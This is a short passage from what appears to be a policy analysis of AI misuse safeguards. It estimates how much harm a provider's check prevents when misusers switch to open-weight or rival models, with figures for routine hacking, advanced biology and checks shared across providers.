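Of the four numbers, the effectiveness people keep after moving depends most on which ability a company protects. For routine hacking, open-weight models are only months behind, so misusers might keep 90% of their effectiveness, and the same check would reduce harm by 13%. For advanced biology, if the best substitute left them with only 20%, the check would reduce harm by 34%. This supports putting the strictest checks on abilities that the alternatives lack, and moving those checks as the alternatives improve.

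The check can prevent more harm if other companies use it too. Suppose half of the harm that moves goes to a provider with the same check, which permanently stops 80% of that half. The harm that still occurs after moving falls from 18% to 10.8%, and the net reduction in harm rises from 22% to 29.2%.
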